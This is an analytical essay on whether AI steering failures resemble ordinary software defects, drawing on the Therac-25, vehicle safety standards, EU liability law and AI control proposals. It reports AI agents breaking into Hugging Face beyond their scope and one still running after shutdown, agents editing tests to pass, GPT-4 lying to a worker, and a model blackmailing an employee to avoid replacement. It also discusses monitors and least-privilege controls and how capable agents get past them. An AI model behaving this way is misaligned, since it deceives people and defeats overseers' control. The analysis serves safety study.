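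Other systems fail only after release. A language model in Google's search engine could not handle negation, so somebody who asked what to do during a seizure got a list of things *not* to do. The last class is failures of communication. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition service, at its default setting, on members of Congress, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence before accepting a match. Amazon's own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that customers did not read.

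From these cases, Raji and colleagues conclude that fears of losing control of an AI system are "extremely premature". They argue that worrying about a system pursuing the wrong objective presumes that the industry can make systems carry out any objective it states clearly. They say that critics who assume this repeat the industry's own sales talk, and they call this habit "criti-hype", a word they take from Lee Vinsel.

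The paper's evidence for dysfunction is strong, but it covers only part of the dispute. The cases end in 2021, and most of the systems classify, score or predict. These systems lacked a capability or exercised it unreliably, so they can't show whether a more capable model would competently do the wrong thing. A system must work before it can work too well, but it doesn't have to work at everything. Four years after the paper, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The agents' failure to stay within their scope was dangerous because they were good at breaking into computers.

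Raji and colleagues also found it hard to define "working". Fitness for the intended use is an incomplete test because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is also incomplete, since a vendor can promise too little to solve the problem. Meeting everybody's expectations is too broad because it includes every ethical complaint about the product. They classified failures instead of defining success. Classifying failures is good enough for a face matcher that picks out the wrong people, but it gives less guidance about an assistant that users ask to do almost anything.

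### Grok in July 2025

One failure of a generative model looked very much like an ordinary software defect. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that the company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and attributed the posts to an update in code upstream of the language model. The update was live for about 16 hours and brought outdated instructions back into use. Among other things, these told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies to extremist posts tended to be extremist too. xAI removed the old code and reworked the surrounding system.

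A change went out, a failure followed, and the company found the change and reversed it without retraining the model. Engineers would recognise every step from ordinary software defects. The case shows that a shocking output is not always a sign of a deep problem in the model's weights.

However, xAI had to find the harmful instructions by testing which lines made a difference. Nobody could have found them by reading, because none of them asked for praise of Hitler. The faulty update explains when the behaviour started and how to stop it, but not why the model turned a few lines about tone into that behaviour. The explanation also comes from xAI itself, and it places the fault outside the language model, which is the company's main product. A company can benefit as much from blaming a bug as from claiming that nobody could control its model.

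Instructions also explain much of a well-known story about GPT-4. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that the model had hired a human to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots, and had lied to him about being a robot. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his version with the transcripts of the experiment. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had told the model to hire somebody on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. They gave it an account, a false name and a credit card, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track halfway through. The testers wrote the plan that Harari credited to the model, but the model came up with the lie, an excuse about poor eyesight that the worker believed.

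### Control by ordinary means

If a model's text depends so heavily on what people put around it, they may be able to make it safe by changing that. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions stayed in charge.

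Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of losing control into two steps. AI systems gain more power as their capabilities grow, and the powerful systems then escape control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be stopped, so they work on alignment, hoping that powerful systems will use their power well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they would intervene at the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring much power.

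People who consider these models broken products see alignment and constant human approval as two extremes, each with limited uses. Alignment leaves safety decisions to the model. Having a person approve every action uses up the time automation was supposed to save. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, checking takes nearly 17 hours, so the person will soon start approving actions without reading them.

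Most of the methods they recommend fall between these extremes and come from older branches of engineering. Take the assistant that somebody asks to tidy a folder, with the payroll files nearby:

- Under the principle of least privilege, the operator gives the assistant access to that folder and nothing else. It can't open the payroll files, whatever text it produces.
- Before release, an audit runs the assistant on copies of real folders to see what it deletes.
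- During use, a monitor compares its actions with the expected pattern and alerts a person when they diverge.
- A circuit breaker stops the assistant automatically at a set threshold, say 50 deletions in a minute. Stock exchanges adopted new ones after automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010.
- A fail-safe puts the system into a harmless state when something malfunctions, for example by making the folder read-only.
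- The operator makes deletions reversible by moving the files to a bin and keeping them there for a month.

None of these measures requires understanding the model's weights. Several would also work against a human intruder, a careless employee or a defective conventional program. Narayanan and Kapoor add newer techniques, such as having a second model judge proposed actions or training a system to pass uncertain decisions to a person.

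They also think companies will discover dangerous behaviour early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. In their account, a system is given more responsibility only after it has performed reliably with less. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, though further research might tell us. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question.

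In this argument, reliability is something to measure and improve. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), a later paper whose co-authors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because it has lagged behind. Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. Suppose each completes 80% of a set of tasks. One always completes the same 80%, so its users learn which jobs to keep for themselves. The other fails at random one time in five on every task, so it has only about a 33% chance of completing the same daily job five days in a row.

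Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to drive much of the improvement in safety, with regulation where markets fell short. They pointed to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a reputation for caution and was ahead, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and dropped out. But they conceded that markets had not made social media safer in the same way, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a product.

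The events of 2026 tested this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, as opposed to wide release, and underestimated how quickly models could improve in particular fields such as hacking. The first two admissions undercut the paperclip argument, which relied on early tests to catch bad behaviour while the stakes were low, whereas at Hugging Face the tests themselves caused the damage.

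They still maintain that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that an extra dollar spent on control is likely to do more good than one spent on alignment. They also note that the agents' behaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm, and that the agents were bad at concealing what they had done. But they reject the view, common among security specialists, that companies need only apply 30-year-old methods. They write that controlling agents is still an unsolved problem, and that it will remain possible as capabilities grow only if companies invest enough in it.

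Least privilege depends on the software that enforces it, and that software has ordinary defects. A careless employee will probably never notice a flaw in the access system, but an agent that is good at finding such flaws may get through one. The same restrictions therefore hold back a weak agent better than a strong one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists the claim that control without alignment is enough among six theses in the original essay that it rejects. The claim does hold for an agent that cannot break its restrictions. Operators can contain more agents by making the restrictions simpler and stronger, but they cannot assume that this will contain every future agent.

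### Plans that a model cannot question

Some critics think the fear of rogue AI rests on a confusion about intelligence. Archer (2026), a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wrote the essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* with Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science at Oxford. They argue that two famous incidents are not evidence of an AI going rogue: the break-in at Hugging Face, and a test in which an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced.

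Their argument starts with chess engines, which can beat any human without ever registering that a game is pointless, because they deal only with legal positions and a fixed goal. In the real world, people keep facing situations that nobody anticipated, and they cope partly by asking whether a setback is only an obstacle or a sign that the plan makes no sense. Archer and Suhendra regard this ability as part of general intelligence. They therefore see a contradiction in the idea of a rogue AI, which would need enough general intelligence to overcome every obstacle in the world, yet be unable to notice that its instructions had become absurd.

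Archer and Suhendra describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story begun by the earlier text and cannot step outside it. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker fits the description well. The text so far contained a woman named Mary Brown who needed help with a captcha, and according to Nautilus, poor eyesight is a statistically likely reason for that. They doubt that a robot body, tools or learning from results would by itself change this, because the system would still interpret every surprise from within the plot.

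The contradiction disappears if generality comes in degrees. To break into a company, a system needs only enough skill for that job, not the ability to overcome every obstacle in the world. It may have that skill without any ability to question the job. Even the ability to question it would not guarantee good behaviour, because someone can understand that an action is absurd or forbidden and do it anyway, as embezzlers do.

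Most importantly, being unable to question its plan doesn't make a system any safer when it can act. A clerk who receives a ruinous order can stop and ask whether the manager really meant it. If Archer and Suhendra are right, a model can't do this in the way that matters, and with access to tools it will carry out the order. On their account, the model has no sinister motive, but it also lacks one of the things that normally stop people from following bad instructions. They say in their subtitle that AIs "still pose risks".

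Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe and finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but it points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware. Azhar (2026) makes the same point in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, using the example of the Morris worm, which had no understanding of anything.

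### Training for the wrong score

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, blames the way companies train their models. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he writes that many people see the Hugging Face incident as a supercar with a mind of its own that wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He suspects it is closer to a car with an impressive engine and dashboard whose steering and brakes don't work. Companies improved the engine because more computing power reliably makes it better.

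Acemoglu attributes these faults mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may measure users' approval, the share of tasks completed or results on a benchmark. These measures only approximate what people want, and Acemoglu thinks that optimising relentlessly for them produces cheating, concealment, flattery and overconfidence. He cites Anthropic, which blamed its own breaches on "recklessness", meaning that its models were willing to do harm to finish a task.

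An invented example shows how this could happen. A coding agent scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Honest repairs succeed 60% of the time, and secretly editing the tests succeeds 95% of the time, so training favours editing the tests. If the company detects some of the edits and scores them 0, cheating scores 0.95 × (1 − d) on average, where d is the share of edits detected. Honest work then scores higher only if d is above about 37%. On a task so hard that honest repairs succeed only 5% of the time, the company has to detect about 95% of the edits. Nearly impossible tasks are therefore especially likely to train a model to cheat. Acemoglu quotes a reasoning log from the Hugging Face agents in which they label the exploit as outside the intended scope, add "task impossible, peers doing it", and conclude that they should carry on.

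The log is also relevant to the argument about plots. The model wrote that the action was forbidden and the task was hopeless, and the agent acted anyway. Archer and Suhendra might reply that the agent was still only extending the plot, but Acemoglu's account better explains why the plot went that way.

He also suspects that training a general model for one task after another distorts the whole model, because each round adjusts the same weights. He compares the result to a house of cards that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. He proposes simplifying the measures so that they are harder to game, and directing models towards narrow applications, each with its own carefully calibrated measures. If a company optimises and uses a model only for legal work, any distortion should stay within that work.

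This is a hopeful diagnosis, because companies chose these training methods and can choose others. But Acemoglu calls the part about successive distortion a suspicion, and says the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. He thereby concedes the first premise of the case for a difference in kind, which is that nobody can read the cause of a model's behaviour from its construction. Even a measure as simple as whether the tests passed can be gamed, because an agent can edit the tests. Narrow use would not have prevented the incident he discusses, which happened while OpenAI was testing agents in a single field, computer security. An agent trained only for hacking could still hack the wrong company. Specialisation would mainly help by keeping that skill out of products that don't need it.

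Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". Few people on the other side would dispute this conditional claim, but they disagree with him about how hard the condition is to meet and whether companies in a race will meet it.

### Uncontrollable as an excuse

The remaining objection is moral. A company that says its product was uncontrollable describes its own decisions as if they were natural events. *Product liability*, an editorial in DT Next, complains that AI companies talk about their programs like parents who regret a teenager's behaviour but disclaim responsibility for it. It argues that a program's complexity does not diminish its creators' responsibility.

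Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to Hugging Face in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They object to words such as "rogue" because these direct investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from management. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model did it may end up building the company's defence. They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held to account.

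Their evidence is a series of events over 64 days in 2026, drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that the rules disallowed, but did not shut it down. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research environment for open ports, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert showed that an internal software tool had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI put partial fixes in place over two days and resumed the work on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models had taken part, shut down the research models on 23 July, and found a last one still running on 29 July. OpenAI had also deliberately loosened its rules for certain workloads.

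Given this record, the incident seems to have been foreseeable. Each of the first three warnings gave OpenAI a reason to stop the test, and stopping it would have prevented the break-in without any advance in alignment science. Nguyen and colleagues are right to object to the word "rogue", which obscures this.

They go further and write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. The timeline shows that OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but not that it could have kept them running at full capability and within their scope. The partial fixes of early July did not achieve that, perhaps because staff did the work badly or because the problem was hard. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, but add that recognising this responsibility does not mean that preventing future incidents is a solved problem.

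The law need not excuse a company because nobody could control its product. California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, though they keep other defences, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would make companies pay for harm however careful they had been, because care cannot remove the risk. People who blast with dynamite are already held to this rule. An editorial in DT Next illustrates it with a tiger, whose owner pays for a bite however well the animal was trained. The example supports the editorial's view of who should pay, but it fits badly with the idea of a broken product, because a tiger that bites a neighbour is not defective.

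## The middle view: hazards without a fault, in engineering, standards and law

If a tiger bit a neighbour, a safety engineer would care more about how the neighbour got within reach of it than about whether the tiger was defective. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose theory of accidents centres on hazards without a fault, told the magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". If she is right, asking whether a generative model is defective is a poor way to find out how dangerous it is.

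### Safety as a control problem

Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, divides accidents into two types. In a component failure accident, one or more parts break, and engineers usually assume that they break at random. In a system accident, the harm comes from how the parts interact, and every part may be working. One of her examples is an accident at a computer-controlled chemical reactor in which no component failed.

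A chemical reactor can have an accident even when its sensors, valves and control program all do what their designers asked. For example, the programmers might be told that whenever a sensor reports a problem, the computer must leave every valve where it is and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reports low oil in a gearbox, just after the computer has added catalyst to the reactor and just before it turns up the cooling water. Because the computer leaves the valves alone, the reactor gets too little cooling water, overheats and vents its contents into the air.

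Better parts would not have prevented this accident. A more reliable valve would still have stayed in the wrong position, and a backup computer with the same instructions would have done the same thing, as the standby unit did on Ariane 5. Checking the program against its specification would not have helped either, because the specification caused the accident.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. *System safety* (2018), a discussion of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her aim of moving the emphasis from preventing failures to "enforcing behavioral safety constraints". In the reactor, the constraint would be that catalyst never goes in without enough cooling water. A program, a mechanical lock on the catalyst valve, or an operator with a gauge and a stop button could enforce it. Any of these would need accurate information about the reactor and a way to act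 in time. Leveson's model, STAMP, also covers the organisations behind the machinery, since managers decide how many operators are on duty and whether anyone repairs the gauge.

The accompanying method of analysis starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the situations that could lead to them. Leveson (2013) writes in *STPA Primer* that it finds more causes than traditional methods do, including many that involve no failure. That is plausible, because traditional methods look for failures. The number of accidents the newer method prevents is less clear. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, which presents the same theory, says scientific comparisons with the traditional tools are only beginning.

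### The Therac-25

Leveson's most famous case is an odd fit for her theory because it involved coding errors. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. Hospitals installed 11 of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

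The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target. This took about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed many of them. The target, the filter and the magnets that spread the electron beam all sat on a turntable. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received far more radiation than intended. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

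On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds, while the program was setting a group of magnets. The program was supposed to check for edits during that time, but it cleared the relevant flag too early and stopped checking after the first moments. Another part of the program, running at the same time, registered the correction and set the turntable for electrons, while the beam remained set for X-rays.

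The machine fired, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The screen showed the patient had received 6 units out of 202. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, but simulations later suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within a month.

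The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised with the operator until he could type fast enough to reproduce the malfunction. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The company's first remedy, about as crude as Microsoft's limit on conversation turns, was to tell hospitals to take the cap off the cursor key and tape over the switch.

The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different bug. A one-byte variable recorded whether the program still needed to check the turntable, and any value except zero meant that it did. The programmer had written an instruction that added 1 to the variable on every pass through the set-up routine, when setting it to 1 would have been enough. A byte can hold values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the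 "set" button when the variable was at zero. The beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient, who received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the 86 his doctors had ordered. If operators press the button at random moments, the program has a 1 in 256 chance of skipping the check each time, and a tester would need about 177 attempts for an even chance of seeing the bug at least once.

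### Why correcting the code was not enough

Both bugs were ordinary faults and easy to correct. For the second, AECL had the program set the variable to a fixed value. But Leveson and Turner argue that correcting the bugs could not have made the machine safe. The best evidence for this comes from the older Therac-20, which also contained the Tyler bug. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The students made unusual editing mistakes that activated the bug, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The bug alone therefore cannot explain the deaths it caused in Texas.

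AECL's record of repairs supports the same conclusion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, although it could never make the switch fail. It redesigned the mechanism and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns that December, the hospital ruled out an overdose partly because it believed this figure. The company's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors altogether and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

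Repairs that did not depend on the diagnosis were more useful. The final changes included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and an independent sensor and lock for the turntable. These would work whatever mistake the software made. An AECL manager told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would also have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima, which had a different cause, if they had been in place by then. The FDA had come to distrust repairs to individual bugs. One of its directors wrote that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced the software was free of other glitches that could seriously injure someone.

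Leveson and Turner conclude that there will always be another bug, and that safety is a quality of the whole system in which people use the software. They add that the Therac-25 accidents were fairly unusual because they involved coding errors, while most accidents involving computers come from requirements that omit something or mishandle some condition.

This is partly encouraging for anyone worried about generative models, because engineers contained errors they had not found in a program that nobody fully understood. But they knew how much radiation was too much, and the harm could come only through one beam, which a circuit could measure and interrupt. An agent with an email account, a web browser and permission to run programs can do harm through each of them, and no instrument measures whether an email is harmful.

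### Cars that endanger people without malfunctioning

Carmakers met hazards without a fault when they began to sell cars that steer and brake themselves. The industry already had a series of standards, ISO 26262, for dangers caused by malfunctioning electronics. They are based on the assumption that a car's intended behaviour is safe, and they cover departures from that behaviour. The assumption fails if a car does what its designers intended and still hits someone.

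A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, as when it omits an uncommon type of road sign, or in performance, when the technology is not good enough for the job. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. This happens because the recognition system has limited accuracy, even though nothing has broken. ISO calls the circumstances that made the system misread the sign a triggering condition. It notes that such causes are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

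The triggering condition sets off an insufficiency just as an activation pattern sets off a dormant fault, and ISO accepts that insufficiencies could be called a kind of systematic fault. It keeps them separate because they need different measures. Fixing a fault restores the intended behaviour, but dealing with an insufficiency may mean changing what the car is meant to do. The manufacturer can improve the sensors, restrict where the function operates, have the car hand control back to the driver, or monitor cars on the road for incidents that nobody predicted.

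Drivers are part of the analysis too. ISO describes a car that steers itself on the motorway while the driver supervises and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. An accident happens only if the car chooses a bad path, the driver doesn't notice, and the camera fails to detect that the driver is inattentive. Suppose the car chooses a bad path once every 10,000 kilometres, drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, and the camera misses a tenth of those lapses. If the three are independent, they coincide about once every 2 million kilometres. But ISO also warns that people misuse a system because they trust it too much. If good performance makes drivers inattentive 30% of the time, all three coincide about once every 330,000 kilometres, even though no component has changed.

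A manufacturer decides how much risk is reasonable by setting a criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which it can derive from traffic statistics. It then tests the car in known hazardous scenarios and looks for unknown ones. It also defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as motorways in dry weather.

### A model with no bounded domain

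A general-purpose chatbot or agent has no comparable domain, since people may ask it for almost anything. That alone doesn't rule out the vehicle engineers' approach, because ISO 21448 also covers fully self-driving cars, whose domain ISO lists as "unlimited". But these cars only drive, so an engineer who cannot list every road can still list what a car may do on one, and most of the ways it can hurt people involve hitting something. Several parts of the method would have to change for a model without a fixed task.

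The analysis would have to begin with losses, because nobody can list every situation the agent might face. An analyst could ask which of the agent's tools can destroy data, spend money or injure a person, and put a limit on each. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* supports this approach by pointing out that nobody has to predict every cause of a shipwreck to provide lifeboats. Each use of a model would then need its own safety argument. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders may run on the same weights, but showing that the first is safe does very little to show that the second is.

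Setting a criterion would also be harder for a chatbot than for a car. If a manufacturer accepts one serious accident per million kilometres, about 3 million test kilometres without one would justify 95% confidence that the car meets that limit, as long as the test roads resemble the roads customers use. Nobody has statistics covering everything people ask a chatbot to do, and users keep inventing new tasks. A developer could count failures per thousand tasks, but the result would depend heavily on which tasks it chose.

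Developers would also need to create a safe way for an agent to abandon a task. Vehicles already have one, which ISO calls a minimal risk condition, and for a car it might mean pulling over and stopping. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. Its operator would have to divide the work into reversible steps or keep the old copy until the new one is complete.

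Other changes are more fundamental. ISO leaves deliberate abuse and cyberattacks out of this standard because another standard covers attacks on vehicles. A language model receives a malicious instruction hidden in a web page as text, like the rest of the page, so assigning attacks to one team and accidents to another is much harder. The method also relies on test results carrying over to the road, where a sign looks the same whether or not engineers are watching. If a model behaved well because it recognised a test, as in Carlsmith's argument, more testing would add little. The control view can in principle accommodate this by putting the constraint where the model cannot reach it, but safety then depends entirely on whether the constraint holds.

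### Old framework or new one

In 2021, Congress instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci advised NIST to presume that AI risks are extensions of the risks of other technology "unless proven otherwise", as Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) reports. Grotto, who had helped guide NIST's cybersecurity framework while at the White House, pointed out that companies will run AI inside and alongside their existing systems, and that credit scoring discriminated against people long before anyone used AI for it.

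He and his colleagues also found a gap in the old framework. Security teams catalogue known vulnerabilities, rate their severity, and install the vendor's patches. But a weakness in a trained model may come from how the model learned its task, so a catalogued weakness might have no patch.

NIST gave more weight to the differences. Its *AI RMF 1.0*, published in 2023, calls the risks of AI "in many ways unique" and has an appendix on how they differ from those of traditional software. UC Berkeley researchers who commented on the draft appendix agreed that some AI risks need their own approaches, and gave the example of emergent properties, such as abilities that nobody planned.

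The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an extension of an old risk can still need a new measure. Grotto's presumption is useful because it requires people who call a risk new to name the existing measure that doesn't work for it. The lack of a patch meets that test, but biased credit scoring does not. However, his advice dates from 2021, before the public had chatbots like Bing's or agents that could break into another company's systems. A presumption that suits a credit-scoring model may not suit these newer systems.

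### Liability without a faulty line

Courts have to decide who pays even when engineers can't agree on what went wrong. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will let courts in the European Union do so without finding a fault in the code. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

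Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not depend on the maker's own specification, so a company cannot avoid liability by specifying very little. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, what other products it may connect to, and the needs of its intended users. They must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release.

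Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates and missing safety updates. A company that keeps changing its chatbot therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the chatbot was safe at launch. Another company that substantially modifies the product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it to others, takes on a manufacturer's liability. That could well include a firm that retrains somebody else's model for a riskier purpose. If a third party helped to cause the damage, for example by planting a malicious instruction on a web page, the maker of a defective product still owes the victim full compensation.

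However, only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company whose agent deletes its customer database and every backup cannot claim, and has to rely on its contract or on other law.

An invented case shows how the classification affects what each side has to prove. A retired man asks the AI agent that controls his heating to halve his bill. On the coldest night of January the agent turns the heating off, and he is hospitalized with hypothermia. The thermostat, the app and the model all worked, and the logs contain no errors.

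If a defect meant a departure from the specification, the man would have to find a requirement that the agent didn't meet, and there may be none. In an ordinary negligence claim, he would have to prove that the company was careless, perhaps by never testing the agent in freezing weather, and that a careful company would have prevented his injury. A company that had tested the agent thoroughly and still missed the problem could win.

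Under the EU rules, the man has to prove that the product was less safe than he was entitled to expect, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. He does not have to prove carelessness. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as test results. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The company would probably reply that nothing malfunctioned, because the agent did what its user had asked. The man could then rely on another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant can show that a defect is likely. The company may try to rebut each of these presumptions or argue that the man was partly to blame.

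It also exempts manufacturers from liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. A developer might invoke this defence by arguing that nobody can predict everything a generative model will do. No court has applied the new rules yet, but the argument looks weak for behaviour that appears in ordinary testing, since people can discover that an agent turns off the heating in January even if they can't explain why. It looks stronger for behaviour that appears once in 10 million conversations.

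The rule for blasting with dynamite, which Porcaro wants to extend to advanced AI, would make most of this evidence irrelevant. The man would only have to show that the dangerous activity injured him. But first he would have to persuade the court that running a heating agent is abnormally dangerous, which it hardly is. The rule would be much better suited to a claim by someone harmed by a hacking agent that had escaped from a test.

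The claim that no amount of care can make a model safe helps the company in a negligence case, because the company can say it did everything possible, but it helps the victim under the dynamite rule, which exists because care can't make some activities safe.

### What the views still disagree about

Engineers can contain a hazard, and judges can award compensation for the harm it causes, without deciding whether a failure to steer the model is a defect. How much protection is enough depends on the facts, particularly the answers to three questions.

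One question is whether developers can repair steering failures, which means finding the cause, removing it, and showing that the failure is gone. People who regard these models as broken products expect that companies could do much more of this if they had to. Those who think the problem differs in kind from ordinary software defects doubt that anyone can show a failure is gone, and safety engineers would rather not depend on such repairs.

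More capable models might fail less often because they follow instructions better, or more often because they find more unintended ways to satisfy an instruction.

The remaining question is whether the failures that persist do more damage as models gain skill and access. Frequency and severity have to be considered together because ISO, like most safety engineers, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. If failures become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm rises tenfold.

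## Whether the failures can be found, repaired and shown to be repaired

Developers who find a steering failure can retrain the model, change its instructions or restrict what it can access. They then test the model again, and if the failure doesn't recur, they usually treat it as repaired. Whether they are right depends on how many tests they ran, how they chose them, and whether they have any other evidence.

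### What a clean test result allows

As with the 3,000 clean tests earlier, a tester who runs n randomly chosen tasks without a failure can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate, p, is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from setting the chance of n passes in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3.

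After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000. If users give it 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 3,000 times a day. The real number may be far lower or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To be equally confident that the model fails less than once a day, the tester would need 30 million tests without a failure.

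The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair. Suppose a failure occurred once in 1,000 tasks and retraining did nothing to fix it. A developer who then runs 1,000 tests still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. With 3,000 tests, that chance falls to 5%.

The rule is also optimistic because it assumes that testers try the same mix of tasks as users and recognise every failure they see. Testers often reuse fixed lists of questions, while users keep inventing tasks that those lists don't include.

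Ordinary software has the same limit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated what testing could show about programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. Such systems have traditionally needed a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

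Removing bugs as they appear does not bring software up to the aircraft standard either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, 11% after two, and 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard. Later bugs cause failures less and less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

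Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using a second model to check a first model's actions, but the two may also fail together if both were trained on similar text.

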